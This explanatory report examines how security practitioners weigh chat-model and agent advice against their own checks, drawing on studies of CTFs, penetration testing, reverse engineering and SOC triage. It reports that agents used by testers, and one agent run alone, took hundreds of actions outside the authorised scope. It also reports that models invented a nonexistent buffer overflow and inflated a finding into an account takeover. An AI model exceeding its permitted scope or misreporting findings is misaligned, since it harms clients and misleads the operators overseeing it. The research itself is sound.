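# How people doing hands-on security work divide judgement between a chat model's advice and their own checks

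## Using a chat model during live security work

Hands-on security work covers testing computer systems for weaknesses, watching them for attacks, and taking programs apart to learn what they do. Many of the people who do this work, called operators here, now keep a language model open while they work. A language model is a program that answers written questions in prose and can also write commands and code. A chat model answers in conversation and leaves the operator to carry out the steps, while an agent runs commands and uses tools itself, under some human direction.

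The operator has to decide whether to follow each suggestion, test it first or ignore it. The difficulty depends a good deal on the task, since mistakes show up within seconds in some tasks and may never show up in others.

### Four kinds of work

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a security contest in which every team gets the same set of puzzles, each with a description, some files and sometimes a deliberately weak server to probe. Each puzzle contains a hidden string, the flag, which a team submits for points. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour contest with 17 newly written challenges on a university campus and gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant, CTFriend. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 of them had never entered a CTF.

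A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems in order to report their weaknesses. The client sets the scope, which is the set of systems the tester may touch. The tester delivers findings, each of which describes a distinct weakness and gives the evidence for it. Nobody tells the tester where to look, and a single result, such as a working password, can prove one weakness and lead to another. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of this work. They also had 40 testers each spend eight hours testing a practice network, 20 with a model and 20 without.

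Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, the readable text its programmers wrote. Analysts do it to understand malware, or to find flaws in software whose makers keep the code private. Their main tool is a decompiler, which turns machine instructions into approximate source code without the original names and comments. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to explain two programs each, one with a model's help and one without, and recorded 109 hours of their work.

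A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. In triage, an analyst decides whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. The analyst first judges quickly whether the alert matters, then looks for related signals, gathers context from the affected machines, and weighs the evidence of a break-in before passing the case up or closing it. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, collected 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to a model over ten months. Of the four sets of logs, only this one comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. The other three come from a contest or from purpose-built targets, where a bad suggestion could waste a participant's time but not harm a client.

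### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an operator is building a practice lab on a Linux machine and the web server will not start. The operator describes the problem to a chat model in a sentence or two. The model cannot access the machine, so its answer depends on what the operator includes in that message. If the operator forgets to mention installing a second web server the day before, the answer will be based on a guess.

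The model replies with a diagnostic command that prints the service's recent log entries. The operator's first chance to check the advice is to read the command, look it up in the manual, and confirm that it only reads the log. This check takes half a minute and rarely matters for a log command, but it matters far more when a command deletes or overwrites something.

The operator runs the command and gets twenty lines back, including a message that port 80, where the server listens for connections, is already in use. The next chance to check comes before pasting those lines into the chat. The answer is often there in plain English, and an operator who reads it can compare the model's next reply with their own expectation. Reading first also gives the operator a chance to remove a password or a client's name.

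After the user pastes in the log line, the model's diagnosis is that another web server has taken the port. This may well be right, but it is an inference, because the log line shows only that some program is using the port. The user can find out which program it is, without relying on the model, by running a different command that lists the program using each port.

The model then suggests stopping the other program and starting the service again. This is the first step that changes the machine, so it now helps to consider the consequences. The model cannot determine who put that program there or whether anybody needs it. In a lab, probably nobody does, but on a client's server it could be running a live online shop.

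The service starts, which partly confirms the diagnosis. The other program may still take the port again at the next reboot, and the operator can check this by rebooting. The twenty lines may also have contained something that none of the model's answers mentioned, such as a warning about an expiring certificate. An operator who looks only at the model's suggestions will miss that warning, even though every suggestion was sound.

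In a troubleshooting loop, the model suggests a step, the operator runs it and pastes back the result, and the model suggests the next step. The operator can check the model's advice along the way but doesn't have to. Most of the competitors Tang and colleagues studied said before the contest that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the contest they typically ran commands straight away.

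### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one's own check would have exposed the error. The lab operator over-relies by stopping the wrong program on the model's advice when a single command would have listed the ports. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice, as when the operator dismisses a correct diagnosis and spends the evening reinstalling the server. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the pair to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which includes "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Disuse often follows false alarms, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, and SOC analysts receive many of them.

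Ibrahim's group defines over-reliance somewhat more broadly, to include handing a system a task that one should have kept. They insist that over-reliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust. Trust shapes what people intend to do, but the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what they do. An operator can deeply distrust a model and still run its command because it is late and the command is ready to use. Survey answers about trust are therefore a poor measure of reliance.

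Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the machine's cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem, such as a certificate warning in a log, because the machine did not mention it.

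Both errors appeared in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Participants acted on incorrect warnings and missed prescribing errors that the software didn't flag. But correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, so abandoning the software would have been a poor remedy. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of work in aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip verification most when their mental workload is already high. But in the prescribing experiment, neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference.

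Prescribing software is also an imperfect guide to chat models. It is built to raise alarms, so when it raises none, that is some evidence that nothing is wrong. A chat model mostly answers the question it was asked, so its failure to mention a certificate is very little evidence that the certificate is fine. People can still easily mistake the omission for an all-clear.

An independent check tests a suggestion without relying on the model's own output, for example by reading the code, consulting documentation or reproducing a result. Asking the same model whether it is sure does not count. Many checks are only partly independent. One tester in the experiment by Yu and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported break-in with a demonstration script that the model had written. Running the script against a real machine was a real test, and its failure exposed a fault. The model then corrected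 the script and the report, and the tester accepted the new version. Unless the tester ran the corrected script, that acceptance again relied on the model's output.

### How each task shows an error

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the scoring system shows whether a flag is correct, however confident the model's advice sounds. But that check comes only at the end. Until then, a hopeless line of attack can look just like a good one that needs another step.

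Somebody has to judge whether each finding in a penetration test has enough evidence. In one report from the same experiment, the model described a suspected password-reset weakness as an account takeover, although nobody had shown a successful reset or a login. The experts who reviewed the testers' reports rejected 25.5% of the candidate findings from people who had a model, because the evidence did not support them or because they were not separate weaknesses. The paper's counts imply that the experts also rejected about 19% of the candidates from testers without a model. Unsupported findings are an old problem, and a tester may never learn which ones were unsupported if the client doesn't dispute them.

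Reverse engineers can often test their predictions about a program by running it. In the study by Basque and colleagues, participants could read the code but not run it, and they submitted a written explanation instead of the flag a contest would have asked for. Two researchers marked each explanation against a list of seven points, with an eighth for a fully correct solution, and gave identical marks to 82 of the 96. This let the researchers tell good understanding from bad, but when participants were deciding whether to accept a model's summary, they had only the code to check it against.

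Feedback is most lopsided in triage. An analyst who escalates a harmless alert will probably hear about it, because a more senior colleague has to spend time on the case. But when an analyst closes a real attack as harmless, nobody has a reason to look at it again unless the intruder trips another alarm. A chat model's wrong advice that an alert is harmless can therefore cause damage that nobody traces back to the advice.

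The same difference limits what researchers can count. They can call something over-reliance only if they know the advice was wrong. Contest organisers know the flags, and people who build practice targets know what evidence would prove a break-in. Singh and colleagues studied live investigations, and set out to describe what analysts did, without evaluating the model's performance. Their logs are the most realistic of the four, but researchers can learn the least from them about whether an analyst was right to accept an answer.

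### From chat to agents

An operator can hand over one command or a whole job. Yu and colleagues distinguish four ways of sharing the work:

- In local assistance, the human analyses the target, decides each step and does the testing. The model supplies a fact, a command or a piece of code.
- In subtask delegation, the human picks a specific task ("find out why this server will not start"), lets the model complete it, and then decides where to go next.
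- In joint decision making, human and model work out theories and plans together, going back and forth.
- In goal-level delegation, the human states the goal, the scope and the limits. The model chooses the direction, plans several steps and carries them out one after another, while the human supervises and steps in as needed.

These categories describe who decides, and they don't always match the kind of tool. The lab exchange began as local assistance. By the third message the model was choosing the next step, though the operator still typed in every command. That is closer to joint decision making, or to an arrangement where the operator has less than a joint say.

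Of the 159 survey respondents who had used a model for penetration testing in the previous year, 18 worked mainly by local assistance, 27 by subtask delegation, 54 by joint decision making and 60 by goal-level delegation. Only 8.8% relied mainly on a chat interface. The main tool was a general coding agent such as Claude Code for 54.1%, a penetration-testing agent for 21.4% and a customised agent workflow for 15.7%. The respondents were volunteers from security communities, and about 96% of responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, so the share of chat users elsewhere could be quite different.

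The trend toward models working without an operator is much less doubtful. In the CTF, Tang and colleagues also ran agents with no operator on the same challenges. The best reached 4,900 of 7,700 points in roughly four hours, which would have placed it second among the human teams. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the two programs from the earlier reverse-engineering study. Three matched the top human group on both programs to within one point out of seven. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that vendors increasingly market autonomous products for SOCs, but that there is still little evidence of how practitioners use them.

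An agent may run a command, read the output and interpret it before the operator sees anything. The operator can check the log afterwards, but the 20 testers who had a model in the penetration-testing experiment left 106,593 log entries between them, and reading those is a different task from glancing at one command before pressing Enter. Evidence about chat models should therefore be applied to agents with some care, and vice versa.

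| Source | Work | What people used | Chat or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, contest logs | CTF | CTFriend, with some background tools; competitors ran the suggested commands | Chat |
| Tang and colleagues, parallel runs | CTF | Four agent systems, no operator | Agent |
| Basque and colleagues | Reverse engineering | Menu functions and a chat box inside the decompiler | Chat-style assistance |
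| Doria and colleagues | Reverse engineering | Nine models with access to the decompiler, no operator | Agent |
| Singh and colleagues | SOC triage | GPT-4 in a browser, with no access to the internet or to SOC systems | Chat |
| Yu and colleagues, survey | Penetration testing | Whatever respondents normally use | Mostly agents |
| Yu and colleagues, experiment | Penetration testing | Claude Code, with a tester directing it | Agent |

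The chat evidence is also older. The SOC analysts used GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024, and the reverse engineers used GPT-4o and models of its generation in 2024 and 2025. People may well keep the same habits of accepting or checking suggestions when they use newer models, but the older models' error rates are a bad guide to what an operator faces at the end of 2026.

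## When a suggestion is worth checking

Checking every suggestion would use up most of the time that a chat model saves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding by Joko and colleagues that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. Operators can't check all of these claims, but simple arithmetic can help them decide which ones to check.

### A simple rule

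A suggestion is worth checking when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss if the operator follows the wrong advice, and c is the effort of checking. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

The rule comes from comparing the average loss with and without a check. An operator who follows the advice unchecked loses p × L on average. An operator who checks spends c every time and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average to errors the check misses. The check therefore prevents an average loss of p × d × L, and it's worth doing if that is more than c.

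Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive almost the same inequality for chains of language-model agents. They tested it only in simulation, but the algebra is the same whoever does the checking. Their version has one extra factor, the chance that the next step doesn't fail for an unrelated reason, because catching an inherited error doesn't help if the job would fail anyway.

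A check is also worthless if no result could change what the operator does next. Over-checking is a mistake, though it rarely gets anyone into trouble. In 32 of the 74 scenarios in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), the best choice was to skip the check. One test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven language models in the study ran it.

### Three cases

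The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the rule works and are not estimates of how often any model is wrong.

| Case | p | d | L (minutes) | c (minutes) | p × d × L | Check pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command in a disposable sandbox | 0.20 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 0.48 | never |
| Long line of attack in a timed test | 0.40 | 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 21.6 | 18.5% |
| Alert the model calls harmless | 0.02 | 0.7 | 24,000 | 15 | 336 | 0.09% |

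In the first case, the operator has a sandbox, a practice machine that can be restored from a saved copy in three minutes. The model suggests a long configuration command, and looking up all its options would take four minutes. It makes sense to run the command without checking it, because even if it were certain to be wrong, restoring the machine would take less time than looking up the options.

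In the second case, a tester with a deadline gets a plausible plan that would take 90 minutes to carry out. The plan works only if the target runs a particular version of a program, which takes ten minutes to confirm. Checking the version before starting saves 21.6 minutes on average. The check is most useful at the start, when L, the time the tester could still waste, is largest. With 30 minutes of the plan left, the check saves an average of 7.2 minutes, less than the ten it takes, so it is no longer worth doing unless the tester has since come to doubt the plan.

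For a plan with many steps, the tester also has to decide how often to check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for a chain of n steps, each of which fails with probability ε, when somebody checks after every k steps and redoes those k steps if they contain an error. If a check takes as much work as v steps, the expected total work, measured in steps, is (n/k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^−k. With 12 steps, a 10% failure rate and a check that takes as much work as one step, the total is 26.7 when checking after every step, 21.9 when checking after every third step, and 46 when checking only at the end. The formula assumes that checks never miss an error, so a real tester would do somewhat worse.

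In the third case, the model calls an alert harmless and supplies a command that closes it and mutes similar alerts. Suppose the model is right 98 times in 100, a missed break-in takes 400 hours to repair, and spending 15 minutes checking the affected machine's own records would reveal seven break-ins in ten. The check saves time on average if the model is wrong more than about once in 1,100 times. Running the command at once would therefore be reckless, even though this advice is a tenth as likely to be wrong as the advice in the sandbox.

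"Harmless" verdicts may also need more scrutiny than alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, language models audited code using an analyser's notes, some of which were false. False assurances that a safeguard existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and often the model searched for the supposedly missing safeguard and found it. Alert triage may differ from code audits. Still, if an analyst pastes in a note that a file is safe, the model's agreement is poor evidence that the file is safe.

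### When running a command is the test

Running the command in the sandbox is itself an independent check, and it takes less effort than reading the manual. It works because the operator can both see a mistake on the screen and undo it.

Suppose the web server can't write to a file, and the model suggests giving every user on the machine permission to change it. The server then starts, but nothing on the screen shows that the machine is now less secure. Running the command has tested only whether the server starts. In a sandbox this hardly matters. If the operator later runs the same command on a client's server, p is the same but L is far larger, and the earlier success is not evidence that the command is safe there.

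A command that overwrites the wrong disk fails the other condition, because the data is gone even if the error shows within seconds. The command that closes an alert fails both, since it runs the same way whether or not there was a break-in, and an intruder may use the time before anybody reopens the case. A sandbox can also be less disposable than it looks, for instance if it shares a folder with the operator's laptop.

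### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The rule is about what would pay. To find out how well people actually sort good advice from bad, researchers need a way to score them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer first, then show them the advice, then let them answer again. They define two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of all cases where they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
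- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their right answer, out of all cases where they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Cases where the first answer and the advice agree don't count, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person then followed.

In another invented example, an analyst judges 100 alerts, then sees a model's verdicts. The two agree on 60. Of the other 40, the model is right on 25 and the analyst on 15. The analyst switches to the model's verdict on 15 of the 25, which gives a relative AI reliance of 60%, and the ten failures to switch are under-reliance. The analyst keeps their own verdict on 12 of the 15, which gives a relative self-reliance of 80%, and the three wrong switches are over-reliance.

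A second analyst starts with the same verdicts but switches on only 8 of the 25 alerts where the model is right (32%) and holds firm on 5 of the 15 where it is wrong (33%). Both analysts follow the model in 18 of the 40 disagreements, so a count of accepted suggestions would be the same for both. But the first analyst ends up right on 27 of the 40 alerts and the second on 13.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with AI advice that was right half the time. Without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance), and people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). So people mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not they should have. When the advice came with the most influential words highlighted, relative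 AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (69.5%).

Other explanations move the two measures in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people more willing to switch to right advice than feature-based ones did, but worse at resisting wrong advice than people who got no explanation. The estimates are very imprecise (0.3 to 32.9% for the gain and 1.0 to 24.6% for the loss), but an overall accuracy score could easily have hidden both effects.

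Ordinary session logs can't yield either measure, because they don't record what the operator thought before seeing the suggestion. An operator who ran a suggested command may have been about to type the same thing, may have dropped a better idea, or may have had no idea at all. Very large collections have the same gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) sorted 489,283 exchanges from general chat logs by how the user replied. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of replies visibly questioned or disputed it. The rest count as "accepting", even if the user checked a manual in another window and found that the model was right.

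Researchers can also collect the first answer well before showing the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with a model's estimates in view. Experts abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Some reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice, since an expert can judge the same image differently on two days. This method is harder to use in security work, because operators often ask the model when they have no first answer to record.

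### Does the cost of checking change what people do?

If people behave roughly as the rule recommends, they should check more when checking takes less effort. The most direct evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI named an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. The researchers counted every acceptance of a wrong exit as over-reliance.

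Without explanations, people accepted more of the AI's wrong exits on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the hardest ones, where tracing the path by eye is slow. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following them through the maze takes nearly as much work as solving it. In one group of 15 people, the path turned blue wherever it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

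Those explanations were unusually good. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path visibly went through a wall, whereas a chat model's explanation of a bad command may not make the error so obvious. Ordinary prose explanations showed no clear benefit in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without them and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The two results are compatible if explanations help only when they make errors easier to see. For an operator, the equivalent of the highlighted path might be the exact log line behind a diagnosis, or a link to the right page of the manual. Chat models rarely offer such links. Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers they analysed, but a written web address in only 1.33%.

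The other large experiment supports the same point less clearly, though it is often cited for it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of company emissions, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. Participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

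The people with this extra work made fewer corrections and left more wrong figures uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort. That is right, but accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without, because the people with the extra work also changed fewer figures that were already right. A fuller statistical model showed no difference in accuracy.

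The experiment also made it more work to report an error, though not to look for one. Some participants may have looked less carefully because they expected the extra work, while others may have spotted an error and not reported it. Operators face similar extra work, since anyone who rejects a model's diagnosis has to come up with another. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), which draws on the accounts of regular users, concludes that a model saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing together are less work than the old way of working.

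The two experiments disagree about rewards. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10%, so most people had little reason to expect it. Some of the errors were also hard to catch even with effort. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. In the decision rule, money can make an error matter more to the person checking, but it has little effect when d is low.

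### Where the rule is weak

The most obvious problem is that operators don't know p, so they use rough cues instead. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant was more likely to verify when an error would have a large impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. These cues are a reasonable substitute for the rule, except that a fluent wrong answer doesn't seem illogical, especially to someone who knows little about the subject.

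A precise p often isn't necessary. The last column of the table gives the break-even point, c ÷ (d × L). In the sandbox no value of p justifies the check, and for the alert almost any value does. Only the timed test calls for judgement, since a tester who puts p at 10% should go ahead and one who puts it at 30% should check first. Mistakes about d may be more dangerous, because an operator who overrates their ability to spot a problem will trust a useless check.

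The rule also treats each suggestion separately, but errors within a session tend to repeat. If the model is wrong about which operating system the machine runs, its next ten commands may all be affected. Anand and Singh show how fast inherited errors build up. If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error and nobody checks, about 40% of tenth steps are faulty. If a check at every step catches half of the inherited errors, the figure settles at about 9.5%. So L for an early suggestion should include the damage to everything built on it, and checking the model's basic assumptions can be worth far more than checking any one command.

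Repetition also makes some checks worse. Anand and Singh distinguish a test that takes few resources but can share the fault it is meant to detect from a reviewer that takes more resources but doesn't share the fault. An operator who checks a repair with a monitoring tool that the model has just misconfigured is using the first kind. However, Schemmer and colleagues note that people can learn to recognise systematic errors but not random ones. If a model keeps making the same mistake, the operator has a chance to notice, though judging by session logs, updating after failed fixes also seems difficult.

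A check can also reject good advice. Let f be the chance that it rejects a correct suggestion, and R the resulting loss. The check is then worth making only if p × d × L is greater than c + (1 − p) × f × R. In the timed test, suppose that f is 0.15 and that abandoning a good plan wastes 90 minutes. The right-hand side rises from 10 to 18.1, which removes most of the gap between it and the left-hand side, 21.6. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, found that such checkers are useful mainly where errors are common or where a person later weeds out the false alarms. Adding more checks doesn't solve this. In the formal model of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), each added check lowers both the maximum rate of accepting false claims and the guaranteed minimum rate of accepting true ones.

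The rule also doesn't account for limited time. An analyst with 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each and can't spend 15 on every one, even if each check would be worthwhile on its own. Each check then means leaving other work undone, so it makes more sense to rank the alerts by p × d × L ÷ c and work down the list.

Finally, the analyst spends the 15 minutes checking, but the client may suffer most of the loss from a break-in. If the analyst feels less than about 4.5% of the 24,000-minute loss, through blame or extra work, then skipping the check is better for the analyst even though it is much worse for the client. The maze bonuses suggest that people respond to their own share of the stakes, and Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias appears to vary with accountability as well as with task and interface. Requiring operators to give their own answer first,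 or showing them confidence levels, can make them think harder about a suggestion, but neither changes who bears the loss from a mistake.

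## Experiments in penetration testing and reverse engineering

In the maze and hotel-review experiments, people got one piece of advice at a time, and the researchers knew which pieces were wrong. Two less controlled experiments, one in reverse engineering and one in penetration testing, had people work on whole tasks with and without a model and compared what they produced. Neither recorded what participants thought before they saw a suggestion, so their data can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance. But both show where a model helped and how some of its mistakes ended up in people's finished work.

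### Explaining a program with a model's help

Basque and colleagues randomly assigned which of the two programs each participant would explain with a model's help. Participants could click on a function (a block of code that does one job) and ask for a summary, a better name for the function or its variables, a match with a well-known algorithm, or a search for vulnerabilities. They could also type questions into a chat box.

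The main measure was the understanding rate, a participant's score out of 8 divided by the minutes they took. Novices averaged 0.07 points a minute with a model and 0.04 without, a rise that the paper reports as about 98%. Experts averaged 0.08 without a model and gained little with one. Novices with a model did not differ significantly from experts with or without one.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because a participant can raise the rate by stopping sooner as well as by understanding more. A score of 3 after 30 minutes gives a higher rate than a score of 7 after 90. Novices with a model matched the experts' rate, but their explanations may not have been as good. With only 24 people in each group, the tests could also have missed a real difference. In another passage, the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the rise far smaller than 98%.

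Participants rated their own expertise. The ratings seem reasonable, since the experts reported an average of six years of experience against the novices' two, and scored 4.79 without a model against 3.12. The two programs may not have been equally hard. Unaided participants' scores on the two did not differ significantly, but over all sessions both experts and novices averaged more than a point lower on an encrypted file manager than on a small server. According to the text, 87% of participants found the programs similarly difficult, but the paper's table of answers shows 31 of 48, or 65%. A difference in difficulty shouldn't favour either condition, because the program that came with the model was chosen at random, but it does make the estimates noisier.

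### Known algorithms and custom code

Having a model changed the experts' speed on some functions more than it changed their overall rate. With a model, they got through four functions that implemented published algorithms, such as Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as text, two to three times as fast. On two functions that contained the program's own logic, experts with a model took more than three times as long as experts without one.

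The model's names for functions followed a similar pattern. On 13 functions that implemented known algorithms, the model chose a correct name 85% of the time and people did so 66% of the time. The paper calls this difference significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, presumably a typo for 0.04. On 37 other functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

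Ease of checking probably explains part of this. If a model identifies a function as Base64, an analyst who knows the algorithm can confirm it in seconds from a few features of the code, and one who doesn't can look up the algorithm. Custom code has no published description to compare with the model's summary, so the analyst has to read the code anyway.

Basque and colleagues suggest that experts used the time they saved on routine functions to work on the harder ones. That would be a sensible use of a model, even though the overall rate didn't change. But the experts might also have spent the extra time sorting out poor summaries of the custom code, and the timings don't show which explanation is right. One expert admitted that, with the model, "I was prone to try to go faster and be less careful".

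### A vulnerability that did not exist

Twenty of the 96 written explanations described something in the program incorrectly. Ten came from people with a model and ten from people without, so there is no sign that the model made misunderstandings more common overall. The model did introduce a new kind of error. Three participants reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory) in the server program, which had no such flaw. All three had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities, and it had suggested an overflow in a different function each time.

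About 20% of the explanations in the study contained a misunderstanding of some kind, and half of those came from people working without a model. EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the study, says in its summary that participants pursued false leads from the model in about 20% of sessions, but the paper doesn't support this.

The three participants spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions in question, so they did not simply copy the answer. Some of that time may have gone into working out the consequences of the supposed flaw, but they clearly looked at the code and still reported a flaw that wasn't there. They could not run the program to see whether the overflow occurred, so the chance that a check would catch the error (d in the decision rule) was low. The experiment therefore probably makes this kind of error look harder to catch than it would be in ordinary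 work.

People who used the vulnerability search more tended to score lower. But participants used it only 34 times, and someone who is already struggling may be more likely to ask a model to find the flaw for them. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether the model's answers lowered the scores.

### Who did the naming

As reverse engineers work out what code does, they replace the decompiler's meaningless labels with descriptive names, add comments and correct variable types. Experts produced an average of 84 such changes with a model and 54 without one, while novices produced 67 and 41. The changes people made by hand were associated with higher understanding scores, but those the model applied directly were not.

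The most useful pattern was for participants to ask the model for a summary of a function and then rename the function themselves. They did this 154 times, and those who did it more had higher understanding rates. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming is part of understanding, because the analyst has to decide what the code is for. If the model applies the name, the analyst can skip that step.

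This is plausible, and it would make renaming a quick check on the model's summary. But people who already understand a function also find it easier to name, so the understanding may have come first. Renaming is also an independent check only if the analyst reads the code, because a name based on the summary alone repeats the model's answer.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison of the ten participants with the highest understanding rates and the ten with the lowest. Both groups used the model about equally often (29 and 37 requests on average, a difference that could be due to chance), but the top group made 1.71 requests per function and the bottom group 3.43. The top group also asked less about long functions. Nine of the ten top performers typically made all their requests about a function on their first visit to it. Asking early might help an analyst, since a summary is most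 useful before one has read the code. Or the pattern might only show that people who understood the first answer had no reason to ask again. The experiment didn't assign participants to ask early or late, so it can't show which explanation is right.

People who often used a model for reverse engineering made about 20 requests per program, compared with 35 for the rest. Making fewer requests had no visible effect on how well they understood the programs.

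### Whether novices gain most

The idea that models help novices catch up with experts appeals to people who train or hire security staff, so it is worth checking against other experiments. The best comparison is a randomised trial with 157 participants, which the research organisation RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave half the participants chat models from 2025 and asked everyone to complete three chains of security challenges.

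The trial's results are similar but much less certain. On the easiest chain, using a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Most of the differences in the trial were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without a model. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which fits Basque and colleagues' finding that a model is most useful when someone first encounters unfamiliar code. This may also help explain why Basque and colleagues found a larger effect, because they gave marks for partial understanding, while a chain counted as finished only when every step worked.

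A smaller experiment suggests that the quality of the model matters. For *REx86* (2025), researchers gave three groups of cybersecurity students three hours to work out what a piece of malware written for the experiment did. The success rate was 53% for students with a small language model tuned for this work, 31% for those with the same model untuned, and 33% for those with no model. With only 43 students in the analysis, chance could explain these differences. Still, there is no sign that the untuned model helped, and its comments were already in the students' files when they started, whether or not they wanted them.

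*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from the training company Hack The Box, also reports contest data in which AI users' advantage in solving challenges was smaller among the best teams. However, the teams chose whether to use AI, and the company sells AI training. Novices probably gain more than experts on tasks that both can do, but none of these results shows that novices can judge a model's answers as well as experts can.

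In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the challenges from the trial to the coding agent Claude Code, running on models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process got stuck. People in the trial had been given up to eight hours. A novice with a current agent may no longer need to understand each step to finish, and so may have less reason to check any of them.

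### Penetration testing with and without an agent

Yu and colleagues tested what happens when people direct an agent of this kind. They matched 40 testers into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member could not use any language model. Only one tester in each group was in the lowest of four experience categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

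Every tester had eight hours, an entry address and a written scope. The practice network had an outer zone that faced the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall. To reach the internal networks, a tester first had to break into something in the outer zone and work inwards. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself, with the same model, network and time limit.

Experts compared each reported finding with the recorded evidence. Accepted findings earned from 1 point for information with no demonstrated effect to 8 points for complete control of a machine or its main function.

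| Measure | 20 testers with the agent | 20 testers without | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean accepted findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Testers with an internal finding | 13 (65%) | 3 (15%) | None |
| Testers who left the scope | 15 | 2 | – |
| Actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

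The tester with the agent had both the higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. Aided testers averaged 9.4 findings in the two most serious categories, against 4.1 for unaided testers, and this gap accounts for 78% of the difference in mean scores. These results are strong evidence that this agent helped testers on this network.

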